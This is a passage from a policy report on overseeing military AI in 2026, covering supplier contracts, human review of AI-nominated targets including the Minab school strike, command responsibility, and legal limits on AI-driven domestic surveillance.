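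6. **Can the supplier switch the model off?** If so, there should be a notice period and a way to finish operations that are already under way.
7. **What happens if the two sides disagree during an operation?** They should have agreed beforehand on who decides, and the decision should not depend on reaching a company executive by telephone.
8. **Do the limits reach subcontractors?** The Pentagon used Claude partly through other companies' platforms, so a limit in one contract may be missing from the next.
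9. **Whom may the supplier's staff tell?** Cleared employees who see an apparently unlawful use need a legal route to an inspector general or to Congress.
10. **What can the government do if the supplier refuses new terms?** The contract should provide for an orderly handover to another company.
11. **Is there a second model ready?** An agency with only one supplier is vulnerable to pressure from it. The replacement needs the same tests, because a leader could also switch models to get rid of a refusal.

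## Checking that human approval of AI-chosen targets is real

Whatever a contract permits, the usual reassurance about AI in targeting is that a person makes the final decision. Human approval is also the main safeguard for software that only proposes targets, because Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough. An officer who studies a target and agrees with the software leaves much the same record as one who clicks "approve" without reading. An inspector therefore has to find out whether the officer could have refused and knew enough to see a reason to refuse.

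### From sensor data to a strike

Militaries organise targeting differently, and work on one target can take minutes or years, but the steps come in roughly the same order. Suppose a decision-support system proposes a warehouse near a port as a target because it seems to hold missiles.

1. Before anyone looks for targets, political leaders and senior commanders decide what the forces may attack and who may approve a strike. Their decisions are on record in the rules of engagement and related orders.
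2. Drones, satellites and intercepted messages supply data about the port. Each item should carry its source and date.
3. The software combines the data and nominates the warehouse, perhaps with a confidence score. An analyst known as a target developer builds a file on it. The file should name the analyst and preserve the software version, the data it used and the score.
4. Other analysts check that the building is what the file claims. They also compare it with the no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as hospitals and schools. The record should show the date of the newest image and the name of anyone who dismissed a warning.
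5. A military lawyer advises on whether the warehouse is a lawful target, and specialists estimate how many civilians a given weapon would harm. Both should put their conclusions in writing.
6. A commander approves the strike, rejects it or sends the file back. The log should show his name, the time and what was on his screen.
7. A crew launches the weapon. A pilot may see children in the yard and turn away, but a ship's crew firing a cruise missile from hundreds of miles off has no such chance. The launch record gives the weapon, the coordinates and the time.
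8. Analysts assess what the weapon hit, and their report should go into the same file.

The commander uses his legal authority to attack at step six, but he chooses only among the targets that reach him, and he sees the warehouse as the file describes it. So the software can influence the outcome more at step three than anyone does later, unless somebody checks its work against independent evidence.

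The political leadership has most influence at the first step. If its rules wrongly treat a class of civilians as combatants, a strike on them will be unlawful even if everyone below works carefully. More than a dozen current and former national security staff told ProPublica that the Trump administration had broadened target categories and lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). An inspector should therefore read the rules before reviewing individual approvals.

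### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They did so with help from the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on software from the US company Palantir.

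A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person reviewing 1,000 targets without a break would have 86 seconds for each. More reviewers would have more time:

| Reviewers on duty at once | Time per target, first day | Time per target, first month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 2 hours 35 minutes |

These figures don't measure how carefully anyone reviewed a target. Militaries keep files on possible targets for years, and staff may have vetted most of the first day's list long before the war. Two countries' forces shared the work, and the number of reviewers is not public. But the count includes only the targets those forces struck. If reviewers rejected one nomination in five, they looked at 1,250, and the single reviewer's time for each falls to 69 seconds. A developer, a lawyer and a commander also each need time for the same file.

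Earlier vetting is the best answer to concerns about the 86 seconds, but it works only if the file is still accurate, so someone has to check it again shortly before the strike. If checking a file against recent imagery took 15 minutes, which is a guess, 1,000 files would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about thirty analysts. Some sites would need much longer. Still, a military that chooses when a war begins can usually find that many analysts or start checking a week earlier. Haste is much easier to justify once the enemy is firing back and its launchers are moving.

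### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026). Iranian state media reported a higher toll. The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. The building had belonged to the base until it was converted into a school more than a decade earlier.

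There is strong evidence that US forces hit the school. Within two weeks, a US official and another source had confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the military's initial investigation pointed to US forces. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission later reported that two cruise missiles had struck the school in a US attack. Trump said in June that he didn't think "it was us", but in July he said that old intelligence or a mistake might have been responsible.

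Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. One told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that this information had not reached the target developers. Investigators also found that military systems did not exchange information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

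Other sources described a more deliberate failure. They told CNN that databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the commanders were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence. If these sources are right, the process produced warnings but failed because nobody had to act on them.

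The no-strike list was also out of date, according to Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. He said staff there knew this, but Hegseth's cuts to the office had stopped their work on updating the list. The list exists to identify buildings like this school, though no one can be sure that a larger office would have caught it.

AI's role is much less clear. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others told Semafor that people had made the mistake. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data tools were at fault, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. The newspaper added that Anthropic's Claude did not create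 targets directly but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." (The Next Web, June 2026). That is plausible, since Anthropic could see little of how the Pentagon used Claude. But it means his assurance about the human decision describes how the system ought to work and is not evidence of what happened at Minab. The same applies to the retired general David Petraeus, who said in October that he believed a person had made the final call.

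An AI system and the people using it can both contribute to a mistaken strike. For example, software might rank a target using an old database entry, and an officer might accept the ranking because the list looks thorough. In this case, though, the evidence for stale intelligence is much stronger than the evidence for any particular failure in Maven, and a paper list could have led to the same strike.

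By 26 November, almost nine months after the Minab attack, the Pentagon had still not published its findings. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked for the Minab findings in July. Representative Jason Crow asked again in October.

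The delay has had practical consequences. Cohen reports that an investigator from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, submitted his findings to the command in April, and that the command let only a handful of officers see material from the interviews. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used that material. The military also completed only two of the three usual stages of damage assessment. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence.

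A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years. Other sources said the two could have run together. One said senior leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's public claims. The agency's director later lost his job. No published evidence shows which explanation is right, but an assessment is a poor check on senior officials if they can cancel it whenever it might embarrass them.

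### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well students on a simulated flight caught a computer aid's mistakes. Some students had the aid, which was usually right, and others had only the instruments, which were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. They could have caught the mistake by checking the instruments, just as a commander could catch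 an outdated photograph by checking its date in the file.

Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn published a larger experiment in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Training may therefore help, but a short course could increase over-reliance if it gives officers confidence in the tool without teaching them how it fails.

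Neither study tested experienced officers deciding whether to kill people. Such officers might take more care, or they might defer to the AI more when superiors press them for targets, so a military would have to measure the rate among its own officers.

The best-known wartime example, Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza, is disputed. In 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that the military relied heavily on the system, and staff reportedly approved some of its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejected the figures and said that such systems aid human analysis and do not replace it. The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, argues that the disagreement matters less than it seems to, because either the procedure was too weak for the pace of targeting, or it was adequate but left too little documentation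 for an independent reviewer to confirm this.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told Newsweek that operators now have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review intelligence. More time alone would not cure automation bias, because the students in the flight experiment could see the correct readings and followed the aid anyway. Reviewers also need a reason to examine the intelligence themselves, and having them write down what they think the building is before they see the software's answer could give them one.

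### Command responsibility

Armies rely on the threat of punishment as well as on good judgement. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is generally criminally liable for war crimes by his subordinates if he had effective control over them, knew or should have known of the crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Cove cites Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

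Whether a commander is convicted for his troops' crimes can depend on whether the court requires proof that he knew about them. A military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control Japanese troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines, and the US Supreme Court let the sentence stand in 1946. But in 1971 a court-martial acquitted Capt. Ernest Medina, the company commander at My Lai, after the judge told its members they could convict him only if he actually knew what his men were doing.

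AI makes command responsibility harder to apply. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. An analyst who passes on its mistake in good faith probably hasn't committed one either, so the commander may have no subordinate's crime to answer for. He is still responsible for his own decision to strike, but a war crime normally requires intent or at least some awareness of the risk. If the software displayed an answer with high confidence, and neither he nor his staff could have discovered that it rested on a bad inference, he can truthfully say that he did not know.

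The Cove gives the example of a commander who receives a recommendation from an AI model at 02:47. A partner country supplied the model, people he has never met spent 16 hours building the intelligence behind the recommendation, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. He has 90 seconds to decide, 30 of which go to his legal officer. No published Australian doctrine sets the standard he must meet. Punishing him for a hidden flaw in the model would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next mistake.

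A commander still bears some responsibility when an AI chooses the target, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A commander cannot inspect a model's internal workings, but he can find out whether anyone has tested it, how old the data are and whether his staff have time to check the target. If he goes ahead without asking, he is partly responsible for not knowing.

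If CNN's sources are right, the commanders of the Minab strike have an even weaker excuse, because the warnings were about the age of the intelligence, which any officer can understand without knowing how Maven works. Such warnings would be better evidence of recklessness than a hidden software error. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. A criminal court would need stronger proof and would have to establish what particular people knew.

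Some of the responsibility may lie with the officials above the commander who set the pace, decided how many analysts to employ and cut the office that updated the no-strike list. These are ordinary policy choices, and criminal law seldom covers them even when they make a disaster more likely. Congress can still hold the officials to account if the records show who made each choice and what advice they received. This is another reason to preserve orders as well as target files.

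### How AI could make review better

Software could help prevent failures like those at Minab. A program could compare every target's file with the newest satellite image, search analysts' old notes and flag a wall that now separates a building from a base. Public online maps and photographs might also reveal a school. People skip steps when they get tired, but a program can run the same check on every target. It can also record each step automatically, so investigators would depend less on what officers remember.

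Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now makes more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a sensible response to a missed note and poorly connected databases, but a less convincing one to warnings that commanders ignored, since they could ignore another program's warnings too. A serious warning should halt approval of the target until a named person outside the team that proposed it has answered the warning in writing.

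The checking program should also be independent of the one that nominates targets. Suppose each fails to recognise one school in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss one school in a hundred. If the errors come from the same outdated database entries, both will miss one in ten.

There is not yet much evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no sign that early use of Maven in Somalia did so, and civilian harm rose after its introduction. Other parts of the campaign may have changed too, so this does not prove that Maven caused the increase, and the software has improved since. But the military should have to demonstrate the benefit before relying on it.

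Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features in AI tools and so do not get them. He worries that AI will speed up an old kind of error, in which nobody challenges a false assumption. He thinks that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

### Testing whether approval is real

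An inspector can start with how long each decision took. The log should show when each reviewer opened a file and when he decided. The inspector should look at the median and the fastest tenth, because a few long discussions may raise the average and hide hundreds of approvals that took seconds. He can then time an experienced officer reading a typical file properly and count the approvals that took less time. Difficult targets should take longer. If reviewers spend the same 40 seconds on a building beside a clinic as on a radar in the desert, they are probably not weighing the difference.

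Review time is easy to fake, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Even a long review may be too short for the number of tasks. The Cove suggests five questions for the legal officer, the first being whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. In a 30-second review, he would have six seconds for each. A unit that adopts such a list should also set a minimum review time, with exceptions only for attacks already under way.

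The rate of rejected recommendations is more informative, but only alongside the software's error rate. Suppose a share *e* of its nominations are wrong, reviewers catch a share *c* of those, and they mistakenly reject a share *f* of the good ones. The rejection rate is then

*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Because the last term cannot be negative, reviewers catch at most *r*/*e* of the errors. If a tenth of the nominations are wrong and reviewers reject one in a hundred, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, so at least 90 of the 100 wrong nominations in every 1,000 get through. A 1% rejection rate would be reassuring if only one nomination in 200 were wrong and outside checks confirmed that reviewers were catching the errors.

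To estimate *e*, a separate team can use fresh evidence to re-examine a random sample of nominations, including some that reviewers approved. The inspector can measure *c* directly by planting known errors in an exercise, such as a file that shows a school under its old military label. Reviewers should not know which files are false, and nobody should plant errors in a live system that could release a weapon. If reviewers catch 60 out of 60 planted errors, their true miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below about 5%.

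It also matters who overrules a rejection and what happens to the reviewer afterwards. Suppose a major rejects eight targets in a night, a general restores six, and the major is in another job by the end of the month. The other reviewers will conclude that rejecting targets can lose them their jobs. The inspector should compare rejection rates before and after such a transfer.

The last test is whether outsiders can reconstruct a decision from the logs. The inspector picks several strikes at random, including some that went well, and gives the records to officers who took no part in them. Using only the records, these officers try to establish which software version nominated the target, what data it used, how old the newest image was, which warnings appeared and who dismissed them. They should also be able to see the approval screen exactly as the commander saw it. Rerunning the software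 is not enough, because the model or the database may have changed since the strike.

For Minab, a good log would show whether the warnings about old intelligence appeared on the approving commander's own screen or stayed in a database that only his staff consulted. Warnings on his screen would suggest that he took the risk knowingly, while warnings left in the database would suggest that someone below him did, or that the system did not show him the risk.

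Congress should receive some information about how people review AI-chosen targets, even though lists of targets and sources must stay classified during a war. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) addresses what legislators should ask the Defense Department about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A committee could receive the median review time, the rejection rate and the number of dismissed warnings every month without learning where the next strike will fall. These figures should come from a copy of the logs that the targeting unit cannot edit.

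## Limiting use by intelligence agencies and by troops at home

Software that builds files on foreign military targets can also build them on people in the United States. Domestic use is the hardest test of civilian control because it can harm the people to whom leaders answer. Voters can punish a president at the next election for misusing the armed forces abroad, but if he uses them against protesters, journalists or the other party, he weakens the people who could remove him.

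Presidents also have good reasons to send troops into American cities. In 1957 Dwight Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to protect nine Black students after the governor had used the National Guard to keep them out of a school. A ban on all domestic deployments would have prevented Eisenhower from doing this. US law therefore combines prohibitions with broad exceptions, and Congress wrote most of these rules before software could do an analyst's work.

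### What troops may do

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Courts mainly ask whether soldiers took a direct part in policing, for instance by arresting or searching people. Other statutes let the military lend equipment to the police and pass on information collected during ordinary operations. It may therefore be legal for the military to use an AI model to rank suspects for the police, even if the ranking largely determines whom they arrest, because soldiers would not make the arrests themselves.

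The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover the National Guard while a governor commands it. Federal prosecutors, who work for the president, have hardly ever used the Act, and the president can pardon anyone they convict.

The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871. A president may send troops at a state's request. He may also send them against the state's wishes if he considers that rebellion or obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He must first order the crowd to disperse, but the Act sets no time limit on the deployment and does not require Congress's approval. In Martin v. Mott (1827), a case about an earlier militia law, the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether the emergency exists. Law-following AI would give little protection here, because the statute makes the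 lawfulness of the deployment depend on the president's judgement.

Two criminal statutes apply specifically to elections. One forbids stationing troops at polling places, except to repel armed enemies, and the other forbids members of the armed forces to interfere in an election. In June 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed further limits on troops at the polls, but the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected them (Hoodline, 2026). Democrats on the committee had wanted to remove any doubt that Congress decides whether troops may be at the polls.

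### The deployments since 2025

In June 2025, protests against immigration raids broke out in Los Angeles. President Trump took control of about 4,000 members of California's National Guard over the governor's objection and also sent some 700 Marines. He called up the Guard under 10 U.S.C. § 12406 rather than the Insurrection Act. That law lets a president call up the Guard to deal with a rebellion, or when he is unable to execute the laws "with the regular forces". He then sent the Guard to other cities, sometimes with the governor's agreement.

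| City | Authority for the deployment | Main ruling | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Federal call-up, over the governor's objection | Judge Charles Breyer held in September 2025 that the troops had broken the Posse Comitatus Act | Ruling on hold during an appeal; Trump had announced a withdrawal |
| Washington, D.C. | The President commands the D.C. Guard; several states sent their own | Judge Jia Cobb held the deployment unlawful in November 2025 | Ruling on hold; troops still there |
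| Portland, Oregon | Federal call-up, over the governor's objection | Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, blocked it in November 2025 after a trial | Government had appealed; Trump had announced a withdrawal |
| Chicago | Federal call-up, over the governor's objection | The Supreme Court refused on 23 December 2025 to let it go ahead during the lawsuit | Trump had announced a withdrawal |
| Memphis | Tennessee's governor agreed | A state judge ruled against it in November 2025 | Ruling on hold; troops still there |

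In the Chicago decision, the most important of these, the Supreme Court read "regular forces" as probably meaning the regular military. Under that reading, a president can use this statute only where the military could legally enforce the law but would be unable to do so. The Posse Comitatus Act usually bars the military from enforcing the law, and the government had not identified an exception that applied in Illinois. The order was preliminary and did not limit the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that the ruling might lead presidents to use the regular military more. In January 2026 Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act in Minneapolis, but a day later he said he saw no reason to do so then.

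AI has no documented role in these deployments. The troops mostly patrolled and guarded federal buildings and staff, and the lawsuits depended on the wording of statutes and on what soldiers did in the street. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose agents some of the troops were protecting, hired Palantir in 2025 to build ImmigrationOS, a system for selecting and tracking people to deport. But that system belongs to a civilian agency and is not evidence that the military used AI against protesters.

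The deployments are still relevant to AI because they needed so many people. Many Guard members have civilian jobs in the state where they serve, and some may know people in the crowd. A commander who could patrol the same streets with drones would need far fewer Guard members.

### The Church Committee and its reforms

Intelligence agencies have both exploited gaps in the law and broken it. Besides the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. and the NSA's collection of telegrams, the Church Committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The FBI had at one point listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. Army intelligence had created files on an estimated 100,000 Americans between the mid-1960s and 1971, many of whom had done nothing more than protest.

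Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the Army's surveillance programme in 1970. The programme had used more than a thousand plainclothes agents, any of whom could also have exposed it. Some of the people under surveillance sued, but in Laird v. Tatum (1972) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the mere existence of the surveillance, and the fear it caused, did not entitle them to do so. People secretly profiled by software would find it even harder to show that they had been harmed.

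The scandal led to several reforms. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. Presidents issued orders restricting what the agencies could collect about Americans, and the Attorney General wrote guidelines for FBI investigations. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a secret court to approve wiretaps of suspected foreign agents inside the United States.

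These reforms worked to some extent, but the ones that rested on executive orders and guidelines were easy to loosen, and later attorneys general loosened the FBI's guidelines. Even FISA, a statute, did not prevent George W. Bush's warrantless wiretaps.

### Foreign intelligence that contains Americans' messages

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the agencies collect from US companies the calls and emails of foreigners abroad. The FISA court approves the programme's rules and scope once a year but not each target. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that person's messages too. Techdirt's *Pulte Appointment Underscores Need To Reform Section 702 Spying* (Richman, 2026) explains that the FBI can search for and read the American side of these conversations without a warrant.

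The FBI has misused this access. A FISA court opinion released in 2023 described one search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and others for people arrested at protests in 2020. After the bureau tightened its procedures, its searches for Americans' data fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 5,500 in 2024. So internal rules can have a large effect when a court oversees their use. But the bureau could also relax many of these rules. An AI model that summarised everything the database held on a person could also make a single search far more intrusive.

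Critics want Congress to require a warrant for such searches. The House rejected that in 2024 in a 212–212 tie. Guariglia (2026) recounts in *Keep Pushing* how a bipartisan group held out for a warrant rule in April 2026 and forced a short extension of the law. The government's main argument is that getting a warrant would take too long, since an analyst who finds an American's number in a foreign plotter's messages may not yet have enough evidence to satisfy a judge. That is a good reason for an emergency exception, but it does not justify searching for campaign donors.

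Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the court had approved a one-year certification in March and that the law lets collection continue until the certification expires. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law, possibly as part of the annual defence act. Expiry dates are useful for making Congress review a power, but the agencies could keep using this one for nine months after it lapsed.

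### How lawful records become a profile

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to search a home or tap a telephone. Courts long held that the amendment did not protect records a person had given to a company, such as a bank. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for a week or more of a mobile phone's location history, because it reveals so much about a person's life. Carpenter concerned records the government had forced a company to hand over, but agencies also buy data from brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think Carpenter required a warrant for location data it had bought.

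Suppose a defence intelligence office fears attacks on recruiting stations and wants to know who might carry one out. It buys location data from phone apps, which comes with advertising numbers instead of names. It adds property records, lists of political donors and public social media posts. An AI system then does the following:

1. It matches a phone that spends every night at one address with the property record for that address, which gives it a name.
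2. It maps the owner's routine, which includes a mosque on Fridays, two visits to a clinic in March and a demonstration in June.
3. It finds the phones that are often near hers. One belongs to the head of her union branch and another to a newspaper reporter.
4. It gives her a threat score based on her posts, movements and contacts.
5. It keeps all this in a file and updates it every day.
6. It puts her on a list of 500 people for investigators to look at more closely.

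These are the six uses of AI that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would restrict. None of them involves tapping a phone or entering a house. The property records, donor lists and posts are public, and the office bought the location data. A court might extend the reasoning in *Carpenter* to object to the complete profile, but the woman would first have to learn of the profile.

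Cost used to strongly limit this kind of work. If an analyst needed two hours for each profile, profiling the roughly 260 million adults in the United States would take 260,000 analysts a year. At ten cents of computing per profile, which is a guess, the same job would cost $26 million. That would remove a practical barrier to profiling the whole population without any change in the law.

The scores would also be wrong about many people. If one adult in 100,000 were planning violence, and the system flagged 90% of those people and only 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1,100 innocent people for every dangerous one.

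The Pentagon says that it uses AI only lawfully, while its critics warn of mass surveillance. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports the Pentagon's claim that its guidelines already prohibit using AI for mass surveillance. Pentagon rules do require an authorised purpose for collecting information about Americans. But the executive branch sets these rules, and finding people who might attack recruiting stations could well count as an authorised purpose. A Biden-era framework for AI in national security prohibited certain uses outright. EPIC notes that NSPM-11, which replaced the memorandum behind that framework, has no similar list of prohibited uses. EPIC also objects that the new memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections cover many non-citizens too.

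There is a reasonable case for letting agencies analyse bought data. Foreign governments and insurance companies can buy the same records, so a ban would leave US counter-intelligence officers knowing less than the spies they are looking for. But the government, unlike an insurance company, can arrest people, and the counter-intelligence argument supports searching for particular suspects more than it supports keeping a file on everyone. In 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required a court order before agencies bought many kinds of data about Americans, but the Senate never voted on it.

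Officials can turn ordinary government records against political opponents even without AI. In 2025 Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, sent the Justice Department allegations of mortgage fraud against several of Trump's opponents, including Senator Adam Schiff, who denied them. Pulte said he was pursuing fraud regardless of party. In June 2026 Trump named him acting Director of National Intelligence, the official who coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies.

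### Domestic limits in the 2026 bills

Senate Democrats began drafting limits on military AI in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Their bills would apply to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The FBI, the CIA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could still use AI in ways the bills would prohibit at the Pentagon.

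Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) has the simplest rule. The department could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from. The rule would cover bought data and would probably prevent the office in the example from profiling everyone. The Secretary of Defense could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons but not this one. The bill does not require a judge to review the legal basis, so the department's own lawyers would normally decide whether it is good enough.

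Gillibrand's bill is more detailed, but it protects only "United States persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents, so it would not cover a foreign student. It would allow AI analysis to warn of a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to military staff or bases. That might permit analysis of a particular suspect near a recruiting station, but not of the whole population. The sixth item on the list ends with an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises, and it is unclear whether this exception applies to the other five items.

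Gillibrand's bill has a weaker clause on bought data than Slotkin's. It forbids using AI on such data for the "primary purpose of circumventing" legal protections. An official could argue that his purpose was to protect recruiting stations, or that no law protected the data.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, appears to go furthest, because it would require a warrant based on probable cause of a crime. But the sentence that requires the warrant also exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If the government's lawyers are right that buying location data is lawful, this exemption could remove most of the protection. The bill would also require the Pentagon's privacy director to assess AI systems that use records protected by the Privacy Act, which would at least give Congress a document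 to request.

According to *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, his HALO Act would prohibit profiling or monitoring people "based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights". The word "solely" weakens the prohibition, because an official can nearly always find a second reason to watch a protester. But the bill would extend its limits to the Pentagon's intelligence, logistics and operational support for other federal agencies. Without such a clause, the military could profile people on behalf of an agency that lacked a comparable system.

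| Bill | When AI may profile a person in the US | Data bought from brokers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | With an individual legal basis | Covered | No judge has to approve |
| Gillibrand | For specific threats, with consent, or with a legal basis | Covered if the main purpose is to evade the law | Leaves out many non-citizens |
| Coons and Reed | With a warrant | Covered | Exception for activities that follow applicable law |
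| Schiff | Not solely because the person exercised a constitutional right | Purchases that would violate the Act are banned | "Solely" is easy to get around |

The best statute would combine Slotkin's coverage of bought data, a warrant requirement, and Schiff's rule on helping other agencies, and it would leave out the exception in the Coons-Reed bill.

Slotkin told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*) that she expected the committee to put her bill into its draft of the 2027 defence act, but the committee mostly used the Coons-Reed text. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association, however, considers the draft's protection less specific than that in the other Democratic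 bills.

Neither the defence act nor the intelligence act for 2027 had become law by early December 2026, so none of these limits was in force. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the House had passed its version of the defence act by mid-October, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft. A combined bill dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes the intelligence act. If it becomes law, an inspector should first check whether it exempts activities that are already lawful, and then whether the limits cover purchased data and support for other agencies.

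Part of the intelligence act will remain secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* notes that a classified schedule of authorisations "has the legal status of public law". Any senator may read the schedule, so senators do not have to rely on the published text to learn what the agencies are spending on domestic analysis.

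The 2026 defence act, already law, requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. A system used by only twenty analysts would not qualify, even if they used it to profile an entire city.

### Technical limits and who could lift them

Engineers could build some limits into autonomous weapons. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests several that would make the weapons harder to use against domestic opponents. These limits include geographic restrictions, a cap on how much autonomous force one person may command, and a requirement that several people authorise an action.

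A geographic restriction, or geofence, is a map stored in the weapon. Before the weapon arms itself, it compares its position with the map and stays disarmed inside a forbidden area. Directive 3000.09 already requires autonomous weapons to keep within geographic limits, but a commander sets those limits for each mission. A domestic geofence would be a standing rule that no autonomous weapon may attack people in the United States.

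Such a rule would need an exception for defending bases against drones and missiles, which could be limited to equipment as targets. It would also need to keep a weapon disarmed when jamming means it can't determine its location, but an enemy abroad could exploit that by jamming the weapon on purpose. The military might therefore want separate versions for use overseas and at home, and someone would have to check which version a unit had brought.

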